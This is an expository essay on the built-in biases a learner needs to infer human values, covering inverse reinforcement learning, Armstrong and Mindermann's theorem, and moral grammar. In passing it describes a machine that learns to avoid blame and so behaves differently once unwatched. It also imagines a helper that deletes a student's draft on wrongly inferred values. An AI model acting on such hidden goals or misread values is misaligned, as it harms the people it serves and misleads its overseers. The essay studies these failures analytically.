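# Built-in priors and inductive biases in learning human values from experience

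## What a learner brings to its experience of human values

Value learning is the process by which a person or a machine infers what people value, or acquires values, from behaviour, examples, feedback or instruction. A programmer could instead write a machine's objective by hand, but nobody has managed to write out everything that people care about. Learning is also difficult, because the learner will face situations that its lessons did not cover. Something other than the lessons has to guide it in those situations, and philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what that must be. It might be a general habit of learning, an innate sense of reward, a stock of moral principles, or some mixture.

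Suppose a child has watched adults approve of some acts and blame others. She has seen a father scold his son for hitting his sister, and a friend call off a promised outing without anyone minding, because everyone had agreed to it. Now she watches a nurse push a needle into the arm of a man who winces but asked for the injection. She has to work out whether the nurse has done something wrong.

### Eight kinds of act

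We can describe each act by three yes/no features: whether it hurts someone, whether it breaks a promise, and whether those affected agreed to it. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of act. A rule labels each kind "allowed" or "wrong", so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules.

Suppose the child has had a verdict on six of the eight kinds of act. Acts that hurt nobody drew no blame unless they broke a promise and the people affected had not agreed. Acts that hurt someone who had not agreed always drew blame. Each verdict halves the number of rules that still fit, so six verdicts leave $256/2^6 = 4$ rules. The two kinds she has never seen are the injection and a variant in which the nurse promised a numbing cream but has run out, and the man tells her to go ahead anyway.

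| Surviving rule | What it makes wrong | Injection | Injection without the promised cream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consent rule | Hurting someone or going back on a promise, if those affected did not agree | allowed | allowed |
| Harm rule | Hurting anyone at all; going back on a promise without agreement | wrong | wrong |
| Counting rule | Any act with at least two of three bad marks: hurt, broken promise, no agreement | allowed | wrong |
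| Patchwork rule | Among acts that break a promise, those without agreement; among all other acts, those that hurt | wrong | allowed |

Two of the four rules allow the injection and two forbid it, and the same is true of the variant. This would have happened whichever six kinds she had seen, because a rule that fits the verdicts so far still fits them if it is reversed on a single unseen kind. For each unseen kind, the surviving rules therefore come in pairs that disagree only on that kind, and a learner that polled them would get a tie, whether it had seen one verdict or seven.

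In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined "bias", as quoted in a 1995 survey by Gordon and desJardins, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. The term does not imply prejudice here. A learner without a bias in this sense can remember its examples but cannot generalise from them.

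Later theorists proved stronger versions of the point under the name "no free lunch". *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates them with a forecaster who must predict sun or rain on three successive days. There are eight possible weather histories. Any forecasting method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If the eight histories are given equal weight, every method is wrong half the time on average. This result depends on the equal weighting, but real weather has patterns, and nobody believes that all 256 rules are equally likely to be the one the adults follow. A method can still learn well if its bias suits the weather, or the people, it is learning from.

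A bias towards simple rules has no moral content, and scientists rely on it everywhere, but in this example it eliminates only half the rules in the table. Written with "and", "or" and "not", the consent rule and the harm rule are equally short, because each mentions each feature once. The patchwork rule needs four mentions and the counting rule five. The bias therefore leaves a tie between the consent rule and the harm rule, which disagree about the injection. The result also depends on the learner's vocabulary, since the counting rule would be the shortest of all if there were a basic term for "at least two of these". The example has only three features, and a richer one might offer more clues, so it does not prove that a simplicity bias must fail, but it does show that "prefer the simple rule" is an incomplete instruction until someone specifies the vocabulary.

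### Where built-in content can sit

Put a machine in the child's place, with the same six verdicts, and ask where its designer could install a view about injections.

One place is the *hypothesis space*, the set of rules the machine can represent. If the feature for agreement is left out, only four kinds of act and 16 rules remain. None of the 16 fits, because the machine has now met both approval and blame for broken promises it cannot tell apart. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) warned in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* that an unsuitable language can make a concept impossible to describe, and therefore to learn. They proposed a framework for extending the language automatically.

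A small hypothesis space also has a large advantage, which a standard result in learning theory makes exact:

$$n = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

Here $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of rules in the space. If the true rule is among them, $n$ examples are enough for the learner to reach, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a rule that errs on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases. Suppose there are 30 features instead of three, and we accept 10 per cent error with 95 per cent confidence. If the space contains every possible rule, the formula gives about 7.4 billion examples, roughly seven times the number of kinds of act, so the learner has to see practically everything. If the space contains only rules that forbid a single combination of features, about 360 examples are enough. But the true rule may then lie outside the space, and the child's six verdicts fit no rule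 of that restricted shape. The guarantee also holds only when new cases come from the same source as the old ones, so 360 examples from a village without a nurse would not settle how to judge the injection.

Even the broad space of 256 rules had assumptions built into it, because someone chose the three features. A blow on Tuesday and a blow on Wednesday count as the same kind of act only because the day is not one of those features. Stenseke quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that whoever builds an induction machine must decide beforehand which things count as similar, and so the machine "will have its 'inborn' selection principles".

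A *prior* is a milder bias that assigns probabilities to rules before the data at hand come in. Suppose the machine's prior weights the four surviving rules 12 to 4 to 3 to 1, in the order of the table. All four fit the six verdicts perfectly, so the verdicts leave those proportions unchanged, and the machine gives the injection a (12 + 3)/20 = 75 per cent chance of being allowed. The confidence above an even chance comes entirely from the prior. But evidence can override a prior, while it cannot override a missing feature. If one trusted adult condemns an injection, only the harm rule and the patchwork rule survive, and the harm rule's share rises from 20 per cent to 80.

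The *training signal* is the reward or error measure that drives learning, such as a brain's innate reward or the loss that a neural network's training reduces. Suppose the machine loses a point whenever its verdict differs from the adults'. All four rules then score perfectly, so this signal doesn't favor any of them. It does determine what the machine gets better at. If the machine instead gained a point for every smile from an onlooker, the same six lessons would train a different skill.

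The designer can also *state a principle outright*. "Harm no one" is a general principle, from which narrower ones might follow, unlike a specific norm such as "return what you borrowed". Read strictly, it forbids the injection. "Nobody is wronged by what they agreed to" is just as general and allows it. Either principle breaks the tie, provided the machine can tell what counts as harm or agreement, which is a lot to ask. A stated principle also need not shape what the machine learns. Stenseke describes designs for ethical machines in which rules fixed in advance block certain acts within a system that otherwise weighs consequences. Such a rule can block an act even when the rule the machine has learned favors it.

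The *learned objective* is the goal that the trained system in fact pursues, and it is distinct from all four of these ingredients. A designer could include the feature for agreement, favour the consent rule in the prior, reward verdicts and conduct that match the adults', and write the principle in as well. Even if the machine then behaves impeccably on all six familiar kinds, it may be aiming either to avoid hurting people who have not agreed or to avoid blame. Both goals produce the same conduct as long as the adults see everything, but different conduct once nobody is watching. The designer cannot determine from the four ingredients or the machine's good conduct which goal it learned. Similarly, a separate proof shows that human behaviour does not by itself determine the values behind it.

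### What "innate" means

In *Innateness in Mind*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers uses "innate" to mean simply "unlearned", and he calls the common assumption that innate traits are fixed for life a fallacy. On his account, an innate trait may be a starting default, such as infants' aversion to bitter tastes, which adults learn to enjoy. It may be a learning system that experience fills in and sharpens. Or it may be a standing bias that a person can override with effort, as physics students perhaps do with their pre-Newtonian intuitions about motion. Innate traits vary in how much they can change, so each has to be investigated separately.

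Some philosophers would rather drop the word "innate". Carruthers reports Paul Griffiths's complaint that it combines three ideas that often don't occur together in biology: that a trait develops reliably across environments, that the whole species shares it, and that evolution selected for it. Carruthers replies that disputes about the innate were always about minds, and specifically about what people learn and what they use to learn it. He keeps Griffiths's three ideas, more or less, as evidence that something is unlearned rather than as the definition of "innate". Empiricists, who trace knowledge to experience, can accept his usage without giving up their position, because they too need unlearned learning mechanisms. Nobody can learn how to learn without some existing ability to learn. Empiricists disagree with nativists about how many such mechanisms there are and how specialised they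 are.

For machines, "unlearned" has to cover whatever a designer builds in before the experience in question. But a system can also bring priors that it learned earlier. For example, a language model trained on a large amount of text before it is trained on ethics brings strong priors from that text to the ethics training.

The line is harder to draw in children. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) had 48 three-year-olds watch an adult take junk out of a rubbish bag, laugh at it, and do something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell along with a piece of wood. A puppet then got the same result in a different way. Over four trials, the children protested an average of 0.81 times when the adult had acted on purpose without addressing them, 0.94 times when she had shown them the action, and 0.19 times when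 she had seemed to do it by accident. These rates are low, and the researchers suspect that some children were too shy to speak up. Still, a single pointless act is consistent with many different rules, or with none, and a fair number of the children inferred that it was the right way to do things.

That is a bias in Mitchell's sense. It concerns norms but contains no moral principle, since it leads a child to expect that there is a right way to do something without specifying what it is. The experiment cannot show whether the bias is innate, because the children had already had three years of adult instruction and may have learned that deliberate acts usually follow a rule.

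### Knowing a value and holding it

The definition of value learning covered either inferring what people value or acquiring values. A learner can do the first without the second. A con artist, for example, needs an accurate picture of what his victim cares about, but he shares none of those values.

Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025), in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, found a difference between what children learned to expect of others and what they themselves approved of. In the study, 99 Boston-area children aged nine to eleven took a slideshow tour of a fictional "Neighborhood X". One group saw residents behave well in eleven small situations, such as a woman posting a letter that somebody had dropped. The other group saw the same people behave badly, with the woman walking past the letter. No slide showed praise or blame. The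 researchers then asked about conduct that had not appeared in the slides, including recycling and keeping a parcel meant for another household. The second group expected far worse of the residents than the first, but the children's own opinions of such conduct did not change. Their behaviour changed slightly. When they divided 13 quarters between themselves and a child from Neighborhood X, the median gift was six in the first group and five in the second. The slides made no detectable difference to how the children responded when the experimenters later asked for help with a dull task.

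The children learned the local norms, partly acted on them when dealing with the locals, and apparently did not keep them once home. The finding about their opinions is weaker than it sounds, because nearly all of them gave highly prosocial answers from the start, which left little room on the scale to register a change. The smaller gifts are also ambiguous, because Schroeder and colleagues could not rule out that the children wanted to punish the residents or saw them as outsiders.

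Protest is better evidence than surprise that someone holds a norm. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* (2024) distinguishes norms from mere regularities by their social consequences, in that people approve of those who conform to a norm and sanction those who do not. A child who had only formed a prediction about snail shells would be surprised by the puppet, but some of the three-year-olds corrected it.

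Carruthers proposes an explanation of how people go from knowing their neighbours' values to sharing them. Someone learning a norm first comes to believe that a certain act would be bad, and that belief then changes how the act feels, through the same mechanism by which expecting relief eases pain in someone who has taken a sugar pill. Similarly, people enjoy a wine more when they think it is expensive, and two-year-olds come to prefer whichever of two things they picked blindly. Carruthers admits that his explanation of the toddlers' preference is untested. If he is right, humans have an innate way of coming to share the values they learn about, and it works for food, dress and dancing as well as for morals. A machine that has learned to predict people's verdicts has no such mechanism unless its training supplies one, and its predictions can serve any objective, including a trickster's.

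### What is in dispute

A learner of values needs some built-in bias, as any learner does. The dispute is over what that bias must contain. On one view, it must include general moral principles, whether in the hypothesis space, in the prior or as explicit statements. Medieval philosophers held a view of this kind when they credited everyone with synderesis, a natural and permanent grasp of the first principles of action. On the rival view, a bias with no moral content can produce the principles along with everything else, given a suitable training signal and enough experience of other people.

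The impossibility results do not decide between these views. Stenseke concludes that the real problem for moral machine learning is to justify the *moral* assumptions that make induction work, but the theorems he cites establish only that some assumptions are needed. Showing that these must be moral requires a further argument about what examples of human conduct contain and what a general learner can extract from them. The conclusion may also differ between a machine that only has to predict what people will say about the nurse and one that has to care whether the man agreed.

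## Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

A machine that could predict everything a person will do might still not know what she wants. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* take a record of what someone does and try to infer the reward function she is trying to maximise, which gives a score to every act in every situation. But people are often bad at getting what they want. A man who leaves home at ten to nine for a nine o'clock train, and misses it, probably did not want to miss it. To infer his wishes from his lateness, an observer needs some view of how people act on their wishes and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour cannot supply that view.

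### Rewards and planners

In their set-up, a reward function $R$ gives each act in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A *policy* is a complete list of what the person does in each situation. A *planner* $p$ is whatever leads from the one to the other: give it a reward function and it returns a policy. All her good sense belongs to the planner, and so do her weak will, her forgetfulness and her false beliefs. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with her behaviour if

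$$p(R) = \dot{\pi}$$

where $\dot{\pi}$ is the policy she in fact follows.

To make the observer's job as easy as they can, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that he already knows the person's entire policy, including what she would do in situations that will never arise. Watching her for longer would therefore teach him nothing. He only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

Their Theorem 1 is that for any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line. Consider the planner that ignores the reward function and returns the policy regardless. It is compatible with every reward function there is, so her behaviour rules none of them out. (The theorem has a second half, which is true by definition: any planner that can produce the policy at all does so for some reward.)

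Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the best course of action unchanged, so that ambiguity is harmless. Someone who always takes the same road may like the road or the place it leads to, but an observer can settle that by watching her in other situations, provided she acts optimally. Here the observer has already seen how she acts in every situation, and the ambiguity remains. Asking her doesn't obviously help either, because her answers are part of her policy. "I wish I had caught that train" is evidence of what she wanted only if people tend to say what they mean, which is a claim about the planner.

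Suppose that a machine has to act on her behalf anyway. Its *regret* is how much worse she fares, by her own reward function, than she would under the best possible policy. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a bound which Armstrong and Mindermann carry over. For any policy $\pi$ that the machine adopts,

$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

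Whatever the machine does, some reward function gives it at least half the maximum possible regret, and by Theorem 1 her behaviour cannot rule that function out. The bound comes from comparing the reward function that has the widest gap between its best and worst policies with its negative. Whatever the machine gains on one it loses on the other, so its two regrets add up to the whole gap and at least one of them must be half of it or more. If the machine only has to decide whether to serve her some cake, which she may value at 1 or at −1, with the opposite value for going without, the gap is 2. Serving and withholding the cake each risk a regret of 2, while tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 whichever value she holds, which is the lowest worst-case regret possible.

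Everitt and colleagues described a robot whose reward readings may be faulty. It gets high readings while standing in the shower, and may suspect that the shower is causing the fault. But if it bakes cakes instead, it can't rule out that the cake readings are the faulty ones. NeurIPS (2018) published anonymous referee reports with Armstrong and Mindermann's paper. One referee thought the paper's result was so close to that of Everitt and colleagues that its real novelty was what it proves about simplicity.

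### One slice of cake

A woman alone with a slice of cake can eat it or leave it, and she eats it. Each row of this table accounts for her choice.

| Planner | Reward for eating | Reward for leaving | What a machine serving that reward would do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent: eats, whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Anything at all |
| Greedy: takes the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Bring her cake |
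| Anti-greedy: takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Keep cake away from her |
| Weak-willed: adds a point to any immediate pleasure | −0.5 | 0 | Help her to resist |

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the first three *degenerate*. The greedy pair looks sensible here only because we have considered a single choice, and plenty of people do eat cake because they like it. In general, it assigns a reward of 1 to whatever she did and 0 to everything else. If she leaves the house at ten to nine and misses her train, it rewards leaving at ten to nine and gives nothing for catching the train. It therefore implies that she has never made a mistake, and a machine that served her on this basis would make sure she did exactly what she was going to do anyway. The anti-greedy pair implies that she has always done what she wanted least, and the indifferent pair implies that she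 wants nothing.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

These accounts look contrived, and Occam's razor is the usual reason to reject contrived explanations. A simplicity bias eliminated two of the four rules about the nurse's injection, so it might also help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing.

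Any compatible pair yields the policy if you apply its planner to its reward. That instruction is very short, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. In the other direction, a short program can build each degenerate pair out of the policy. For the greedy pair it needs "score 1 if the act matches the policy, otherwise 0" and "pick the highest score". Put the two steps together and, for every compatible pair $(p, R)$,

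$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \;\le\; K(p,R) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of those few extra instructions. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest there are.

A similar argument applies to reversed values. If we start with the pair that correctly describes the woman, reverse the sign of every reward, and make her planner reverse the sign of its input before doing anything else, the two reversals cancel and her behaviour stays the same. The new pair is only a couple of symbols longer or shorter than the original, but under it she wants the opposite of everything she actually wants.

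Theorem 1, the regret bound and the compatibility of the three degenerate pairs are proved outright. The two results about simplicity are proved only for a "reasonable" programming language, one in which the extra instructions are short. Someone who already knew the correct planner and reward could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for that pair and every other pair takes a very long program to describe. In that language, simplicity would find the right answer at once. Switching languages changes all complexities by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. The referee who questioned the paper's novelty also objected that an earlier draft's result meant little if the constant was large, and asked for an upper bound. The final version gives no bound, and counts a language as reasonable if $c$ is a number "that we feel is intuitively low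 enough". I would call the two simplicity results semi-formal, and fairly convincing for any language a programmer would use.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the *sensible* pair, the one people would endorse, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. As support, they point to how intricate human error is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to get such details right. Different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, individuals change their minds about what was rational, and in several thousand years nobody has found a simple procedure for telling wants from mistakes.

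Armstrong and Mindermann tried other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help, because the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

### Would the same argument defeat physics?

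Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and a critic can point out that this split also has degenerate versions. The universe might have begun as an empty void with a law that specifies every later event, or with its whole history already written down and a law that does nothing. Nobody concludes from these possibilities that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

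The critic can also attack the conjecture directly. A woman's wants and habits of thought may be very intricate and still be the shortest description of her behaviour, because they produce it. Any brief description of her policy would then have to include her wants and her way of reasoning. The indifferent planner would contain both, unlabelled, and would be slightly longer than the sensible pair.

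One reply is that the sensible pair contains more information than the policy, because it also specifies how far each of her acts fell short of what she wanted. For the degenerate pairs that information is trivial, since she either always succeeds or always fails. A program that produces both her behaviour and a detailed account of her errors should be longer than one that produces only the behaviour, unless some short procedure can derive the account from the behaviour, and nobody has found one. But if the shortest program for her behaviour already computes it from her wants, producing the account as well takes little extra code. The critic seems to be right that the conjecture is open.

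The analogy with physics is weaker. Someone who knew the outcome of every possible experiment would need little more from a physical theory, even if he still wanted a tidy one. The observer in the theorem knows what the woman would do in every possible situation, but he still has to decide which of her acts were mistakes. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a later post about the theorem, contrasts this task with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we attribute beliefs and desires to a thing to predict what it will do. The observer attributes preferences to the woman so that he can satisfy them.

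Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, just as two cancelling minus signs leave a physical theory's predictions unchanged. But a machine that acts on the reversed reward works against the person whose behaviour it learned from. A strict simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of length, so a difference of ten bits would favour one version by about a thousand to one. Those odds would reflect only whether the language has a shorter expression for "pick the highest" or for "pick the lowest".

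### Noisy rationality

In practice researchers assume a planner. The commonest assumption is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better acts more often but not always:

$$P(a) \;\propto\; e^{\beta V(a)}$$

Here $V(a)$ is the value to the person of act $a$ and its expected consequences, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks what is better for her. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random. If cake is worth one point more to her than no cake, she eats it 73 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 95 per cent of the time at $\beta = 3$. The assumption excludes the anti-greedy account, in which $\beta$ is negative, only by requiring $\beta$ to be positive.

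Noisy rationality handles random slips well, since they cancel out, but repeated errors in one direction lead to wrong conclusions about values. Suppose that the woman would rather leave the cake, all things considered, but eats it on eight days in ten. An observer who sets $\beta = 1$ starts out thinking it equally likely that eating is worth one point more to her than leaving and that it is worth one point less. After ten days he favours the wrong hypothesis by about 400 to 1, and more data of the same kind makes him more confident in it, with odds of about 66 million to 1 after thirty days.

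*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. He has underestimated the work, as people generally do. An observer who instead attributes the delay to short-sightedness might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine trying to help him might then delete the draft so that he can enjoy writing it again.

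A person's errors can help an observer infer her values. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a case in which two possible rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away regardless of which reward is larger, so her behaviour does not reveal which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so an observer who knows that she is an optimist can learn her preference. His inference suffers when he has the wrong model of her errors.

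Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes the standard models can tolerate. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can still recover the person's full ranking of policies if it has the wrong value for $\beta$, but not if it makes any other mistake. It can still identify the best policies for her as long as her most likely action in each situation is the best one, which isn't true of the cake eater. A learner that assumes perfect rationality can tolerate no mistakes. None of the standard models can tolerate a wrong guess about how steeply the person discounts the future, although a narrower hypothesis space can remove this problem. For instance, the discount rate doesn't matter if the learner knows that only one particular step carries any reward.

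Those results count any difference in ranking as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the distance between the inferred reward and the true one, and found that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that none of the three main models is robust to small perturbations of the behaviour. All of these results are worst-case mathematics and include no measurements on people. The observer has no guarantee of inferring the reward accurately, but may still do well in ordinary cases.

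### Learning how people err

If any fixed planner is likely to be wrong, a machine might try to learn the planner too. Theorem 1 shows that it cannot do this from behaviour without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues looked for weak assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also that either the machine is given her goals in some of the tasks or her planning is close to optimal. For the second version, they trained a neural network to imitate a perfect planner, then let it adjust to the observed behaviour.

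They tested this on simulated people moving around small grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted. Each type also had a noisy version. The score is the share of the possible reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

| What the learner assumed | Average score |
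| --- | --- |
| Perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Same planner across tasks, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Same planner across tasks, planning close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Same planner across tasks, nothing more | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. Without a push towards rationality, the network learned almost useless rewards but predicted behaviour well. When the grids' walls moved, it predicted the perfect planner's moves 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started out near-rational, which had learned better rewards.

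Shah and colleagues were disappointed overall, because a neural network plans imprecisely. When they replaced it with an exact planning procedure, the score for a perfectly rational person rose from about 87 per cent to 98. But the exact procedure scored under 9 per cent on the noisy version of the same person, so I don't think the result shows that fixed assumptions are better. The experiment was also small and involved no real people.

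### From one value to another

Even an observer with the right planner will see only a fraction of what a person cares about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, although he has never met the cousin or seen how he behaves around scorpions. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health.

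De Font-Reaulx thinks that machines could do the same. People want many things because those things lead to others, and this gives their values a structure that an observer can reason along in both directions. Someone who gets a flu vaccine probably wants to avoid the flu, and someone who wants to avoid the flu, and believes that vaccines work, will probably want one. He writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

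$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is what $o$ is worth in itself, and $\mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$ is the difference that $o$ makes to the expected value of a further outcome $x_i$, by the person's own beliefs. Say that having the flu is worth −10 to the man who winced at the nurse's needle, that not having it is worth 0, and that he thinks the injection cuts his risk from 30 per cent to 10. The impact is then −1 − (−3) = 2. If the pain is worth −0.5, the injection is worth 1.5 to him in total. That explains both the wince and the request. If he believed that he was already immune, the impact would be zero and he would refuse.

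An ordinary reward function does not record why a man wants an injection. A learner that watches him ask for one may conclude that injections are rewarding in themselves, and it would then wrongly expect an immune man to want one too.

I find this a persuasive account of how people fill in one another's values, but it does not overcome Theorem 1, and de Font-Reaulx does not claim that it does. It assumes that people pursue their ends sensibly, given what they believe. The formula also cannot determine whether a value is positive or negative. All the equations still hold if every intrinsic value and every total value is reversed, and they then describe a man who longs for the flu and asks for the injection out of perversity. Inferring one value from another carries forward whatever the observer assumed, so he still needs some initial knowledge of the person's values. The account also cannot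 identify what people value for no further reason, unless the observer has some other way of knowing.

A man might smoke only because he believes it is harmless. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should serve what the smoker wants or what he would want if he knew better, and observing his behaviour cannot settle that question.

### What the theorem requires

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a value learner needs *normative assumptions*, which link behaviour to values and which it cannot get from observing behaviour. People must already use such assumptions, because they judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree, even though the theorem applies to them as much as to machines.

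"Normative" is a slightly misleading word because the assumptions need not be moral. Examples are "people mostly do what serves their ends", "people plan alike in similar situations" and "pain is usually unwelcome". Even a con artist relies on all three. A moral rule such as "harm no one" could not replace them, since a machine cannot determine what harms the woman with the cake without first establishing whether eating it was a mistake.

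The theorem also leaves open where the assumptions come from. A designer can write them in, as Shah and colleagues did, or evolution may have put them into people. A learner might also draw on evidence other than behaviour. For example, a child feels her own hunger and notices what she does about it, so she knows both what she wants and how she acts on it. She must still assume that other people resemble her.

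Looking inside someone's head raises the same difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a full house that only one unlikely hand can beat. Her opponent, Bob, bets as if he has that hand, and she calls. She may want to win money and think, given the odds, that he doesn't have it. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think from his confidence that he does. Reading the program she runs might tell us which explanation is right, but only if we already knew which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob.

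So a value learner needs some assumption that does not come from the behaviour itself, but this can be as weak as the belief that other people are built roughly like the learner and mostly pursue what they want. That is much less than an innate set of moral principles. The claim that a learner also needs such principles has to be supported in other ways, for instance by what children know about right and wrong before anyone could have taught them.

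## The case for an innate moral grammar

The most detailed modern case for inborn moral principles borrows from linguistics. Noam Chomsky argued that children could never work out the grammar of their language from the speech around them without a *universal grammar*, an innate set of unconscious principles that limits what a human language can be like. John Mikhail, Susan Dwyer, Gilbert Harman and Marc Hauser have suggested that moral knowledge resembles knowledge of a language. On their hypothesis, people judge acts by a *moral grammar*, a partly innate system of rules and concepts that they mostly cannot put into words.

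In a review of Mikhail's *Elements of Moral Cognition*, Phelan sets out the argument that a moral grammar exists. An English speaker can tell whether any of an unlimited number of new sentences is well formed. Her mind is finite, so it must contain something like a recipe for judging them. People can also judge an unlimited number of new acts right or wrong, so Mikhail infers that they have a recipe for that too. This inference is plausible, but it does not show that the recipe is innate. Chess players can tell whether a move is legal in a position that no one has ever reached, using rules they had to learn.

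Mikhail takes the analogy between morality and grammar from the political philosopher John Rawls, along with a distinction between the principles that produce people's judgements and the ones they profess. When researchers ask people to explain their judgements on hard cases, the principles they cite do not fit those judgements. Mikhail therefore infers the rules from the judgements, as a linguist infers grammar from sentences.

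### From an act to a verdict

His main evidence comes from *trolley problems*, short stories in which someone can save several people through an act that harms another. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and Ian pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. The collision kills the man but slows the trolley, and the five survive. In another, Hank throws a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one man instead of five. Only 10 per cent of participants thought Ian's act was permissible, while a large majority accepted Hank's.

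A rule that counted only deaths would treat the two stories alike. On Mikhail's account, people unconsciously convert each story into a richer description and then apply rules to that description. This table lists the steps in the conversion.

| Step | Ian | Hank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put the events in order | He touches the man and throws him off; the trolley hits him and slows; the five escape | He throws the switch; the trolley turns; the five are safe; it hits one man |
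| Find the causes | The collision saves the five | The turn saves the five and also causes the collision |
| Mark effects as good or bad | The rescue is good, the harm to the man bad | The same |
| Work out intentions | He aims at the rescue and needs the collision to achieve it | He aims at the rescue and has no use for the collision |
| Attach legal labels | Three batteries, all of them means to the rescue | One battery and one homicide, both side effects |
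| Apply the rules | The ban on intentional battery forbids the act | The principle of double effect permits it |

In law, *battery* means touching someone without consent. Ian commits three batteries by touching the man, throwing him off the bridge and causing the trolley to hit him. Ian needs the man's body in the way but doesn't need him to die, since the five would be just as safe if the man survived. Hank meets the conditions of the *principle of double effect*, which allows an otherwise forbidden act if the person intends only the good effects, the good outweighs the bad, and no morally better option is available.

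The stories rarely mention what anyone intends, so people have to fill that in. Mikhail proposes that they start from a presumption of innocence, assuming that a person pursues good and avoids evil unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed an observer of behaviour needs.

Mikhail's rules would also settle the question of the nurse. *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* (Demont, 2013) quotes the legal definition Mikhail relies on, under which a touch is battery if it lacks the other person's "express, implied or hypothetical consent". The man asked for his injection, so the nurse commits no battery. A child who had this concept would have something to guide her choice among the four surviving rules.

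Demont sees two ways the child could have acquired the concept. If it is innate, somebody has to say what would count as evidence that a small child tacitly grasps a definition written by lawyers. If she has internalised it from the people around her, then experience has supplied the main part of the grammar, and what remains innate may be little more than an ability to follow causes and guess at intentions.

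Mikhail tested twelve trolley cases. The grammar fits Ian's and Hank's well, but it fits some of the others less well. Victor throws a switch that drops a large man off the footbridge. Ned sends the train round a loop of side track, where it hits a heavy man whose body slows it down. Oscar does the same, except that a heavy object slows the train and the man happens to be standing in front of the object.

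| Case | Verdict of Mikhail's rules | Participants who thought it permissible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ian | Forbidden | 10% |
| Victor | Forbidden | 37% |
| Ned | Forbidden | 48% |
| Oscar | Permitted | 62% |
| Hank | Permitted | A large majority |

Mikhail treats the most common answer as the one that reflects the underlying grammar. In Ned's case, that is the answer of the 52 per cent who would forbid the act. Phelan thinks this step is dubious. Speakers of a language overwhelmingly agree about which sentences are grammatical, so linguists can usually rely on their own judgment. But participants are almost evenly split over Ned, and the theory implies that nearly half of them are mistaken.

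Phelan's review gives the percentages without sample sizes, so the 52 per cent for Ned may not be distinguishable from an even split. Distinguishing the two at the usual 95 per cent confidence level would take about 2,400 people, while about a hundred people per case would be enough to establish the 14-point gap between Ned and Oscar. The data may therefore support the claim that people care whether a harm is a means or a side effect, but not a rule that forbids what Ned did. Even then, the distinction changes the verdict of only about one person in seven.

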